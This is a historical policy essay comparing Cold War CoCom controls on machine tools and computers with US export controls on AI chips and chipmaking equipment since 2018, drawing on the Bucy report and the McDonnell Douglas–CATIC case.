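# From Machine Tools to AI Chips: How Export Controls Changed Between the Cold War and 2018–2025

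## Background on export controls, machine tools and AI chips

An export control is a legal rule that forbids people to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists three reasons for such controls from the American law of 1979: keeping scarce materials at home, supporting foreign policy, and stopping exports that would add significantly to a hostile country's military strength. The military reason lies behind two long American efforts. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies withheld machine tools, computers and much else from the Soviet bloc. They agreed on what to withhold through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris. Since 2018, the United States has built a second set of controls around advanced computer chips, aimed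 mainly at China. In both efforts, governments had to decide which items to withhold if they could deny a rival only a few.

Export controls can cover only a few items in practice, because every item on a control list costs some exporter a sale and gives some official one more thing to check. CoCom kept its list secret, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study written in 1979, reports estimates of its length based on national lists and interviews. The embargo list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it had fallen to 118, partly because tensions had eased and partly because European members wanted to trade, and in the 1970s it had about 150. Entries can be broad or narrow, so these counts are only a rough measure of how much was controlled. The essay *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares the two regimes, argues that adding items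 weakens the controls, because a longer list is harder to enforce and gives allied suppliers more reason to defect. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had the same worry when he promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of technologies.

### What a control attaches to

An exporter who wants to ship a controlled item applies for a licence, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or approve it with conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers this licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations mainly cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

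An export control can depend on the item, the destination country, the recipient, and the recipient's intended use of the item. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* adds the recipient's other conduct, such as financing a weapons-proliferation project or forwarding freight for it.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on both the item and its destination. The exporter finds the item's number on the Commerce Control List, notes the reason for control listed beside it, and looks up that reason on a chart of countries, where a cross means that the sale needs a licence. Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009), in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, show that an American firm could at the time sell an advanced milling machine without a licence to any of 31 countries, including Germany and Japan, but needed one to sell it to China.

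Controls on users and uses reach further because they can apply to goods that are not on any control list. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Under controls on use, for example, BIS prohibits unauthorised exports for nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological weapons programmes.

Governments combine controls on items, destinations, users and uses because each has a weakness. Customs officers can check an item and its destination, but a buyer in a permitted country can ship the goods onward. A ban on a named company is quick to impose, but the company can reorganise or buy through a firm that is not on the list. A control on use addresses the underlying concern directly, but it depends on what the seller knows or can find out about a customer's plans.

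Controls also differ in strength. CoCom divided its industrial list into three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I goods unless the whole committee approved an exception. They could sell List II goods up to a set quantity. They could sell List III goods freely, so long as the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to the committee.

A licence requirement often falls well short of a ban. Watts and colleagues found that BIS handled 217 applications to export five-axis mills, grinders and related machines between 2001 and 2007. It approved 184, denied three and returned 30 without a decision, mostly because the applicant had not supplied technical details or explained the end use. The low refusal rate probably understates the effect of the rule, since a firm that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. Licence conditions can also restrict exports.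 Under U.S. conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for certain AI chips bound for China, the seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting tool, a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across it, a grinder wears down its surface with an abrasive wheel, and a press bends or stamps it without removing any metal. All of them control how the tool and the metal move relative to each other, and the quality of that control largely determines how accurate and complex a part can be.

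Operators originally controlled machine tools by hand. Numerical control replaced manual control with programmed instructions, and in a modern machine a dedicated computer moves every part. Engineers call the possible movements axes. Three are straight lines (left and right, forward and back, up and down), and two more are rotations of the cutter, the table that holds the workpiece, or both. A machine that coordinates all five at once can keep its cutter at the right angle to a surface that curves and twists, such as a propeller or turbine blade. With fewer axes, the operator has to stop and reposition the workpiece, sometimes on another machine, and each new set-up can introduce errors.

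Watts and colleagues, drawing on a Defense Department list of critical technologies, report that five-axis machines have military uses in making large aircraft structures, quiet submarine propellers, small gyroscope parts and even nuclear weapons. But licence applicants also wanted them to make moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. Because nothing in the machine itself ties it to either kind of use, it is hard to control its export without also restricting civilian trade.

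Machine tools matter beyond the parts they cut. CECIMO, the European industry's association, calls them "mother machines" in *Machine Tools* because they make the components of all other machines, including other machine tools. If a country sells a rival the milling machine that makes submarine propellers, rather than a single propeller, the rival can make propellers for as long as the machine runs, which may be a long time. In 1978, 40 percent of the machines in use in the American machine-tool industry's own plants were more than twenty years old, according to the National Research Council's *The U.S. Machine Tool Industry and the Defense Industrial Base* (1983).

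The same study describes the machine-tool industry as a small part of the national economy that had a major effect on how quickly and efficiently the country could produce military equipment. Time's *The Key to Rearmament* dates from an earlier generation, when American machine-tool production was months behind schedule and the shortage held up every weapon that needed parts made on these machines. It describes machines that bored rifle barrels, stamped car fenders and cut turbine blades for jet engines. The largest weighed 404,000 pounds and shaped a 32-foot section of an aircraft wing with one or two workers tending it.

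### AI chips and the machines that make them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To train the model or get an answer from it, a computer has to multiply and add those numbers an enormous number of times, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores suited to working through varied tasks in sequence, while an AI chip has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work in parallel. The best-known kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia designs the leading GPUs.

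A processor can only calculate quickly if data reaches it quickly, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. They also join many chips with fast links so that a whole data centre can work on one model. The resulting capacity is usually called compute. One difficulty in controlling compute is that, while a propeller cut in a Norwegian workshop has to cross a border to reach a foreign navy, the result of a calculation can be sent abroad over a cable without moving the chips.

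Many chip designers, including Nvidia, send their designs to a contract manufacturer called a foundry. Manufacturing starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another adds a coating that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, to print a tiny copy of the pattern on the coating. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film exposed underneath. The factory repeats this cycle many times and must align each layer almost perfectly with the one below. Finally, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and packages them, with the HBM beside the processor.

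The finer the pattern a lithography machine prints, the more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit on a chip. How fine the pattern can be depends heavily on the wavelength of the light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and can print finer lines in a single exposure, though a manufacturer with DUV machines can achieve some of this fineness by exposing the same layer several times. Besides lithography, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists design software, special materials, deposition and etching tools, and packaging and testing equipment as parts of the supply chain for advanced chips.

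A few companies in a few countries make the most demanding of these machines, so American officials who wanted to limit China's use of them could approach those countries' governments about specific firms. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the second Trump administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop staff of the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron from servicing their companies' products in Chinese plants. Such a restriction makes sense only if the machines are hard to keep running without their makers' help.

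Chip factories depend on machine tools. ITIF's *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025), from an American technology-policy institute, notes that machine tools make the robotic arms and joints that chip factories use for very fine assembly work. Machine tools also depend on chips, since a five-axis milling machine needs a computer to steer it.

### From 1949 to 2026

Washington began to require licences for exports to the Soviet bloc in late 1948, and the Export Control Act of 1949 gave peacetime controls a firmer legal basis. CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 and closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Its members keep a common control list but make their own licensing decisions, and the agreement names no target country. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the president broad authority over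 exports with no expiry date. BIS issued its first broad rules on advanced chips for China in October 2022. On 15 November 2026 it released a rule on remote access, which took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rule as a control on use. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any destination if it knows that they will be housed in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), which now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

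Both the Cold War controls and those of 2018–2025 restricted computers as well as production machines, but American officials in the later Cold War put most weight on the ability to manufacture, while their successors put it on computing power. Metalworking machinery was the first of the ten groups on CoCom's embargo list, though the order may be only a matter of numbering, and electronic and precision instruments were the sixth. By 1979, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, computers and related technology were among the most frequent entries. A later notice in the Federal Register describes one half of the American rules of October 2022 as covering advanced chips and supercomputers and the other as covering the equipment that makes chips. Five-axis machine tools were still on the American control list in 2009, fifteen years after CoCom closed.

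## Why CoCom controlled the means of production

CoCom's members seldom disagreed about their separate lists for weapons and nuclear materials. They argued about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods and had ten groups, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The first four were mostly equipment for factories and power stations: metalworking machinery, chemical and petroleum equipment, electrical and power-generating equipment, and general industrial equipment. The next two were transport equipment, and electronic and precision instruments. The last four were metals and minerals, chemicals, petroleum products, and rubber.

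An export control list depends on a view of where an enemy's strength comes from, and the American view changed twice. During the Korean War, many officials regarded all of Soviet industry as support for the Soviet army. From the mid-1950s, the allies concentrated on restricting goods that would reduce the West's lead in military technology. In 1976, a Defense Department task force argued that it was most important to withhold design and manufacturing knowledge, and that most finished products could be exported.

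### The war economy

A country can use the same steel, bearings and machine tools to make tractors or tanks, and a government that plans the whole economy can order its factories to switch. On this reasoning, anything that strengthens industry also strengthens the army, so it is hard to decide where a control list should stop. *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) describes early American policy as a virtual embargo on military and industrial goods, and on many consumer goods. The policy aimed to deny communist countries anything that might increase their economic or military potential.

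Soviet economic policy gave this view some support. *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report by the Foreign Operations Administration, which ran American foreign aid, describes a "lopsided war economy" whose planners put steel, coal and heavy machinery ahead of food and clothing. By Premier Malenkov's own figures, heavy industry grew from 34 percent of Soviet industrial output in 1924–25 to 70 percent in 1953. The economist Mishustin wrote in 1941 that the country imported foreign machines above all to become technically and economically independent, so that it would no longer need to import. Western sales of machine tools therefore helped the Soviet Union reduce its need for Western suppliers.

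In February 1951 the State Department sent President Truman a report, now in the CIA's *Processing and Manufacturing* file, estimating how much the Soviet bloc still needed from outside. It put the bloc's imports at little more than 1 percent of its total output, but these imports, apart from China's, were largely goods the bloc needed for military preparation and industrial growth. The bloc depended heavily on foreign machine tools. Western firms had built roughly 35 percent of the machine tools in use in the Soviet Union, and about 75 percent of the specialised ones were foreign. Most of this equipment was more than five years old, and Soviet factories were running short of spare parts for it. The percentages are rough, since they are intelligence estimates about a secretive country, but they explain why machine tools were such an obvious target.

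The State Department advised against a complete embargo on the Soviet Union and its European satellites because it concluded that controls on a few weak spots, such as precision tools, bearings and electronics, would achieve most of the same result. It thought that losing these imports would impair the bloc's capacity for a long war of attrition but make little difference to its ability to fight a short general war.

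The allies needed persuading. Early in 1950, according to Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, the United States had 167 items on its list of goods with direct military uses or advanced technology, and about 300 more on a list of goods of general industrial significance. That year an official complained, in a memorandum titled State Department's *East-West Trade* in the department's published records, that Western Europe had not accepted part of the American embargo list or most of the list of restricted goods. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, CoCom's embargo list more than tripled in length. The estimates in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* run as follows:

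| Date | Items on the embargo list | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Allies settle CoCom's framework |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| March 1954 | 265 | Before that year's list review |
| August 1954 | 170 | After the review |
| March 1958 | 181 | Before the next major cut |
| July 1958 | 118 | After the cut |
| August 1965 | 161 | After the 1964 review |
| March 1976 | 149 | After the review of 1974–75 |

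According to American government documents that Mastanduno cites, the 1954 review cut the embargo list from 270 items to 167, very close to the estimates. It also cut the list of goods under quantity limits from 80 items to 23, and the list of goods that members only watched from 124 to 62.

Some metalworking entries in a control schedule from the 1950s covered a whole class of machine, such as jig borers (which drill very accurately placed holes), grinding machines, gear-making machinery and metal rolling mills. Others applied only above a certain size, as with the largest planing machines, forging hammers and presses. The schedule also listed machines specially designed to mill aircraft skins, bore jet engine compressor cases or polish turbine blades, and electronic controls that correct a machine continuously while it cuts. It covered spare parts too, which Soviet factories were short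 of in 1951.

The machines for making jet engines would belong on almost any list of strategic goods. But most gears go into civilian machinery, so banning every kind of gear-making machine makes sense only if a country's general engineering capacity counts as a military asset.

### Economic warfare or economic defence

European governments objected that a ban this wide amounted to economic warfare. The State Department had expected this objection, and in a 1951 report in the CIA file it urged Washington to keep to the idea of "economic defense", because other countries were more likely to tighten their controls under that name. The distinction had some substance, since economic warfare tries to weaken a rival's whole economy, while economic defence withholds only the goods that would add materially to its military power.

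Trade with the East also mattered much more to Western Europe than to the United States. Britain bought 30 percent of its imported coarse grain from the Soviet Union, and Denmark stood to lose 22 percent of its energy supply if Polish and Czechoslovak coal stopped coming. Mastanduno adds that Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had overrun a few years earlier, were especially wary of provoking the Soviet Union. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, British negotiators also told the Americans that controls on non-military goods for China would not achieve their purpose and would look like economic sanctions.

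By 1954 the US Foreign Operations Administration defined strategic goods as those that would contribute significantly to the Soviet bloc's war-making power. It conceded that even bicycles and typewriters might help an enemy by strengthening its economy, and it thought this a good reason to stop all trade during an actual war. In peacetime, however, the West also gained from the trade. The two sides of the argument could therefore agree that exports helped Soviet industry and still disagree about whether the West got enough in return.

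### Quality against quantity

NATO's military plans provided a better reason for a shorter list. During the Second World War, the United States had prepared to outproduce its enemies. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) describes how the allies gave up that approach in the following decade and came to rely on superior technology to offset the larger Soviet forces. Military planners call technology used this way a force multiplier. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* points to the NATO Council's decision in December 1952 to prioritize improving the quality of its forces over increasing their numbers.

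If NATO was counting on having better aircraft and submarines than its opponent, a Soviet factory that could match Western precision was a much greater threat than one that made more tractors. Machine tools still belonged on the list under this theory, but the best reason for withholding one was the accuracy or complexity of the parts it could make. The strategy also required the West to keep its technology from the Soviet Union and to keep developing new technology, because any lead would eventually run out.

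Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. During the negotiations over the 1954 revision, a member of parliament named Wilson complained in the House of Commons that orders worth tens of millions of pounds were waiting on the result. Hansard (1954) records that he treated machine tools as the test of any agreement. The embargo list shrank by about a third that August. Time's *Cutting the List* reports foreign businessmen's case for further cuts: the embargo had not noticeably stunted Soviet industry, it was making China more dependent on Moscow, and it was depriving the West of markets it badly needed. The businessmen had an obvious interest in this argument, but the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, raised a similar objection in early 1958. He told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union was already a powerful industrial state and that trying to prevent it from becoming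 one was out of date. By July CoCom had cut the list by roughly another third.

The wider theory lasted longer in Washington. In June 1957, as Gray notes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the stricter controls on China as a way to slow its industrial growth and limit its ability to turn that growth into military action. In 1962 Congress amended the export law to restrict goods that could contribute to a hostile country's "military or economic potential", but the national security clause of the 1979 law mentions only military potential.

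According to a National Academies summary, CoCom set out criteria for strategic goods in 1978. An item qualified if it was specially designed for military use, or if it contained unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces. It also qualified if the communist countries were so short of it that they could not close the gap in a reasonable time during a war. This last test is much like the State Department's 1951 search for weak spots.

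### The Bucy report

In the early 1970s, during détente, the United States and its allies approved the export of large vehicle and semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union, and American companies sold it some highly advanced machine tools. The Defense Department asked a task force of its Defense Science Board, a body of expert advisers, to examine what technology such exports gave away. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, chaired the task force, and its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report.

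Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments, and solid-state devices such as computer chips. Most of their members came from companies in these industries, including Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. Each group examined the state of its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, assessed the communist countries' capabilities, and considered how technology might reach them. Machine tools were not one of the four subjects, but the task force believed that studies of other technologies would not change its basic findings.

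The subcommittees all concluded that "the detail of how to do things" mattered most. The critical knowledge lay in design and development for jet engines and in manufacturing for semiconductors. The airframe and instrument groups stressed the experience an organisation builds up over years of working together. In every case, a country that acquired such knowledge could use it to make further advances, and nobody could take the knowledge back.

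The task force proposed concentrating controls on three categories of export:

- **Arrays of know-how.** A seller provides a whole body of design and manufacturing information and teaches the buyer to use it. This can transfer almost all of current American practice in a fairly short time.
- **Keystone equipment.** This is the manufacturing, inspection or test equipment that completes a production line and allows the buyer to use it fully.
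- **Products that come with extensive know-how.** A sale of computers or jet engines, for example, may include detailed instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them.

Keystone equipment is the category that bears most directly on machine tools. Suppose a shipyard has the furnaces, cranes and ordinary lathes it needs to make submarine propellers, and lacks only a five-axis milling machine to finish the blades. The milling machine is the keystone because everything else on the line is general-purpose equipment that the shipyard can buy almost anywhere. The task force thought that computer-controlled equipment would often be the keystone, because it is fast and precise and can be programmed to make many different products.

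### How know-how travels

The task force also ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. Turnkey factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, came first. All four subcommittees rated the next three highly effective: licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and technical exchanges with continuing contact. All four gave the lowest rating to licences without know-how, sales of products without operating and maintenance data, undocumented proposals, commercial literature and trade exhibits.

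Sales near the top of the ranking are those in which the seller does the most to teach the buyer. A licence can rank second, ninth or thirteenth, depending on how much instruction comes with it, because a patent alone gives a company permission to make something but does not show it how. Processing equipment ranks sixth if the seller supplies the know-how and eleventh if not. The task force wanted tight controls on these machines despite their rank, which reflects how much a buyer learns from the sale. A buyer can learn little from a keystone machine and still use it to make parts that it could not make before.

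The members admitted that the ranking was somewhat arbitrary. It rests on the judgement of people who knew these industries well, and the close agreement among four separate groups gives it some weight, but it does not measure how quickly any particular buyer learned. Their claim that engineers can rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a finished product apart also rests on judgement rather than measurement. That claim is the main support for their advice to free most products from control.

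### Evolutionary and revolutionary advances

The Defense Science Board saw the purpose of controls as protecting lead time, the number of years by which American technology was ahead. Officials could estimate lead time from what a country could already manufacture and how fast it was improving. A country with poor infrastructure and little research would advance slowly, one with good infrastructure and research comparable to America's would advance faster, and a competent country taught by a foreign company would advance fastest.

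The right policy then depended on how the United States had gained its lead. Most technologies improve through small, evolutionary steps. When two countries are on the same path, the one behind tends to catch up even under export controls, because it learns from its own work and from knowledge spreading around the world. If a Soviet factory would master a process by itself in three years, refusing to export it gains the United States three years at most. Officials should weigh that gain, and might approve the sale once the gap is small. If they approve it too early, the buyer gets many small improvements at once and makes a large jump.

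A revolutionary advance is a jump based on a new concept. The task force wanted the government to withhold every key element of such an advance from a country that had not made it. It also thought secrecy would work better for these advances because few people understand a breakthrough at first, its owners know it is valuable, and competitors may need experience in an unfamiliar field before they can use it.

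This is a sensible way to think about what refusing a licence achieves, but it is hard to apply. The task force's graphs of technological progress have no numbers, and the task force acknowledged that revolutionary advances are unpredictable. An official reviewing a licence application would have to decide whether a machine embodied a breakthrough or an incremental improvement, and the experts best able to tell often worked for companies that wanted to sell it.

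### Freeing products and distrusting promises

The Commerce Department received more than 200 licence applications a day, and the task force complained that it gave them all equal attention. Sales of ordinary products took up time that officials needed for factories, training and joint ventures. The members wanted a much shorter CoCom list, on which the only finished products would be those of direct military significance. They suggested asking of each export:

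1. Does it have significant military uses in itself?
2. Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability?
3. Does the seller take active steps to transfer technology?
4. Is the technology in a form that helps with design or manufacturing?
5. Is the technology changing quickly?

The task force wanted officials to rely on what a product could do instead of on the buyer's promises. Under the existing system, a buyer could often obtain a restricted product by stating that it was for civilian use. For some computers, the seller also had to check how the customer used the machine. A small or medium-sized computer might require occasional visits from the seller's representative, while a large one could require on-site staff and detailed monthly reports on its use. The task force doubted that companies enforced these conditions rigorously, since they would have to report their own customers. A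 promise also could not prevent a factory from using a versatile machine for military work, or make engineers forget what they had learned.

A truck factory on the Kama River, which Western companies had built as a turnkey plant, later became a well-known example. Wallerstein and Snyder report evidence that the Soviet Union used trucks from the factory to support its 1979 invasion of Afghanistan.

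### From the Bucy report to law

The Defense Department took up the idea quickly. In 1977 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown defined critical technology as unpublished technical data that could significantly help an adversary's military. Overly records that the definition applied whether the declared use was military or civilian. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress expressly adopted the task force's recommendation to focus on technology instead of end products. The Act also directed the Defense Department to draw up what became the Militarily Critical Technologies List, giving priority to arrays of know-how, keystone equipment, and goods that came with advanced instructions.

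The new thinking also affected CoCom's work. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, American specialists preparing for CoCom's 1979 list review considered whether each item was keystone equipment and whether a buyer could extract the technology by reverse engineering.

Washington accepted Bucy's argument for controlling know-how but freed few of the products he had hoped it would release in exchange. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration extended controls on both technologies and end products. When the National Academies examined the American control list in 1987, it had 240 entries on 128 pages, and metalworking machinery was still the first category.

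### Where military knowledge ends

Controls on know-how are hard to confine to military matters, because an engineer who learns to build a better airliner engine can use much of the same knowledge on a bomber. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, by the historians Krige and Daniels (2023), argues that from the 1970s the main goal of the American system was to stay at least one technological generation ahead of competitors as well as enemies in militarily significant goods and know-how. It quotes a 1984 memorandum in which the British computer manufacturer ICL complained of "technological imperialism". The company suspected that Washington was using national security to preserve American firms' lead over Western rivals.

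The Bucy report offers some support for this suspicion. The task force drew on subcommittees made up mostly of company executives. It pointed out that American companies in competitive industries had long distinguished between protecting small improvements and protecting breakthroughs, and it applied that lesson to the Cold War. But it considered exports to allies only as a possible route to communist countries, so the report is weak evidence that anyone meant the controls to hold back Western competitors, even if they had that effect.

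Historians also disagree about how central know-how was to the system as a whole. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024) examines Krige and Daniels's emphasis on it from the British side. Concern about know-how was older than the Bucy report. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policies and Programs in the Economic Field* shows that by 1951 CoCom's members had agreed not to let exports of design data, technical assistance or specialised tools defeat the embargo. Yet in 1976 the Defense Science Board found that some member governments still lacked the legal power to control technical data, though they could control products.

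## What became of machine-tool controls and how computers came to the fore

CoCom's members met every week to consider exceptions, one-off requests to sell something on the embargo list. By the mid-1970s computers made up most of the value of these requests. The committee approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, according to a presidential report printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978). The president told Congress that computers made up so much of the total because they had many genuine civilian uses. American firms also led the world in computers. As *Multilateral Export Control Policy* points out, this may be why the United States filed about half of the requests for exceptions, even though it wanted the strictest embargo.

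The first three columns below come from the presidential report, with values in millions of dollars. The last column is the computer figure divided by the total.

| Year | All approved exceptions | Computers | Computers' share, as printed | Computers' share, from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 56 | 21 | 23% | 38% |
| 1972 | 124 | 66 | 39% | 53% |
| 1973 | 106 | 80 | 50% | 75% |
| 1974 | 119 | 120 | 66% | over 100% |
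| 1975 | 185 | 147 | 64% | 79% |
| 1976 | 162 | 123 | 52% | 76% |
| 1977 | 214 | 168 | 63% | 79% |

The percentages are shares of value, not of the number of requests, and they do not match the totals beside them. In 1974 the value of computers apparently exceeded the value of everything CoCom approved. The president's staff left four very large cases out of the figures for 1973 to 1975 to avoid distorting them, but that cannot explain the gaps in 1976 and 1977. The printed shares for those two years do not match the value of all requests either. Still, computers make up at least half of the value in both columns from 1973 onwards.

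Exceptions to the CoCom embargo only partly show what the allies were withholding. They made up less than 1 percent of members' exports to the communist countries, and they show which embargoed goods firms most wanted to sell. A machine that nobody expected CoCom to release would hardly appear among them.

The United States restricted exports of equipment for making electronics more tightly than exports of computers, following the Bucy report's advice to guard the means of production more closely than the product. In 1977 it blocked a $5.6 million sale of equipment and know-how for making power transistors to the Soviet Union, and another sale that would have helped Romania make advanced integrated circuits. It also refused licences to several American firms that wanted to export equipment for making integrated circuits, although the technology was at least ten years old and the buyers said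 they would make parts for televisions and other civilian goods. It cited the wide military use of such circuits and the backwardness of Soviet technology.

By March 1975, computers were the only item that CoCom still controlled more strictly for China than for the Soviet Union, out of 42 it had singled out in 1969. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how American delegates told the committee in 1968 that no computers should go to China, because they could make nuclear warheads more efficient and missiles more accurate. Japan and Britain wanted to sell computers there. In 1972 the Japanese government hoped that its prime minister could take some to China as gifts, but it could not get CoCom's approval.

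### The cost of a long list

The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) estimated that about 40 percent of American manufactured exports, worth $62 billion, needed some kind of export licence in 1985. Computers were the largest category on the control list. The Commerce Department approved $26.1 billion of exports in this category under individual licences alone, although the country exported only $15 billion of computers that year. One reason for the gap was that officials classed many other products as computers because they contained a microprocessor.

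A U.S. customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." One American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a laboratory instrument to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because it contained processors and disk drives, which factories in several countries made by the million. Meanwhile, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc.

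Consultants hired by the panel estimated that export controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, which they thought could mean nearly 200,000 fewer jobs and about $17 billion less national output. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of the direct cost, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc made up only $1.4 billion. The rest came from paperwork, refused licences, lower research spending and lost profits at foreign affiliates.

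These figures estimate only the cost to the United States of having stricter export controls than its allies, because the consultants compared the actual rules with a hypothetical system in which every CoCom member applied the same controls. The panel acknowledged that people might dispute the assumptions, and it declined to base its recommendations on the result.

A 1984 rule change provides better evidence, though only for one industry. In April the Commerce Department removed licensing requirements for about half the categories of analytic instruments, and by the third quarter American instrument exports were roughly 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Late that year the department restored many of the controls, and by the third quarter of 1985 exports were 12 percent lower than they would have been without them. The panel's analysts adjusted for exchange rates, prices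 and foreign industrial output, but other market changes could still have affected a comparison over so few months.

American controls hurt American firms most where customers could buy elsewhere. Of the 170 companies that answered the panel's survey, 38 percent said existing customers had expressed a preference for non-American suppliers to avoid the controls. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that trying to stop the spread of numerically controlled machine tools and powerful computers was increasingly futile because American firms no longer had a monopoly on either.

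Some critics wanted a shorter list of controlled items. In December 1988, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* described a report that urged the government to concentrate on items of compelling military importance, such as supercomputers and advanced systems for making semiconductors. The report also called for tighter controls on international computer networks, which could carry circuit designs and manufacturing instructions almost anywhere.

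### American machine tools in China

Controls on machine tools weakened when CoCom closed. Until March 1994, every member had to agree before any of them could sell China a five-axis machine. After that, the former members still required licences, but each could decide for itself without notifying the others in advance. A trade-association column arguing the manufacturers' case, American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, claims that in the mid to late 1990s Washington refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese customers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. From 2001 to 2007, BIS refused only three of the 217 applications it handled for five-axis machines. If the column's figures are right, either American policy had softened by then or firms had stopped applying when they expected a refusal.

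A sale by the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas shows why American officials hesitated. In 1992 the company agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for both military and civilian aviation. It later arranged to sell CATIC machine tools from a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. According to *Export Controls* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, 19 of the machines needed individual licences, including ten five-axis machines. McDonnell Douglas valued the machines at about $5 million, but CATIC had written that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the airliner programme, which was reportedly worth about $1 billion.

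CATIC said it would install the machines in a Beijing machining centre that it had not yet built. Defense Department officials doubted that the centre was a credible customer, and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the machines could do more work than 40 airliners required. Commerce Department officials replied that the machines were 9 to 26 years old and that China could buy similar or better ones elsewhere. Their age was a weak argument, because owners can fit old machine tools with new electronics and many American aerospace plants were using machines about as old.

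The agencies approved the sale in September 1994, with conditions. CATIC had to store the machines in one place until the centre was ready and use them only for the airliners and related work. Meters would record how long the machines ran, and McDonnell Douglas would report on inspections every quarter. The day before the approval, American diplomats reported that CATIC had not yet decided where to build the centre. In November the partners halved the number of airliners they would build in China.

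In March 1995 McDonnell Douglas found six of the machines at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as motorcycles. Only one of the six was a five-axis machine. Another was a press for shaping sheet metal into large aircraft parts, which McDonnell Douglas later found partly installed in a building designed for it. The Commerce Department suspended the licences for four machines that had not yet left the United States and refused to let the six diverted machines stay in Nanchang. They went to an airliner plant in Shanghai, although the press did not arrive until August 1996. The plant already had two presses and had no plans to use the third.

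GAO concluded that the Chinese had moved the machines to Shanghai before anyone could misuse them. The case shows that a buyer broke its promises, but not that China made weapons with these machines. The company's inspection uncovered the diversion. The meters would have been less useful because, as some officials had pointed out during the review, they record how long a machine has run but not what it has made.

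### Chinese machine tools

Some industry officials told GAO in 1996 that China would need five to ten years to mass-produce five-axis machines to Western standards. Thirteen years later, Watts and colleagues counted 20 Chinese and 22 Taiwanese manufacturers, offering a total of 176 models. Chinese firms had gained some of their expertise through joint ventures and acquisitions. In 2005, Dalian Machine Tool Group bought 70 percent of Zimmerman, a German manufacturer of large five-axis milling machines, partly as a base for research and training. Buying a company also gives the buyer access to its engineers' experience, which the Bucy task force had most wanted to keep from the Soviet Union.

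Watts and colleagues concluded that some Chinese and Taiwanese machine tools were comparable in quality to American ones, and available in large enough numbers to make the American export control on them ineffective. They could not show this for grinders. They judged quality by how accurately a machine positions its cutter along a straight line, using survey answers, brochures and websites. Most of the Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers did not publish a usable figure, and those that did used several different standards.

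Among smaller machines rated under one international standard, the Chinese models were accurate to within 8 to 12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and the American ones to within 3 to 35. The ranges overlap, but the best American machine was more than twice as accurate as the best Chinese one. These figures support the study's recommendation to ease exports of machines whose accuracy China could already match and to add an accuracy limit to a control based only on the number of axes.

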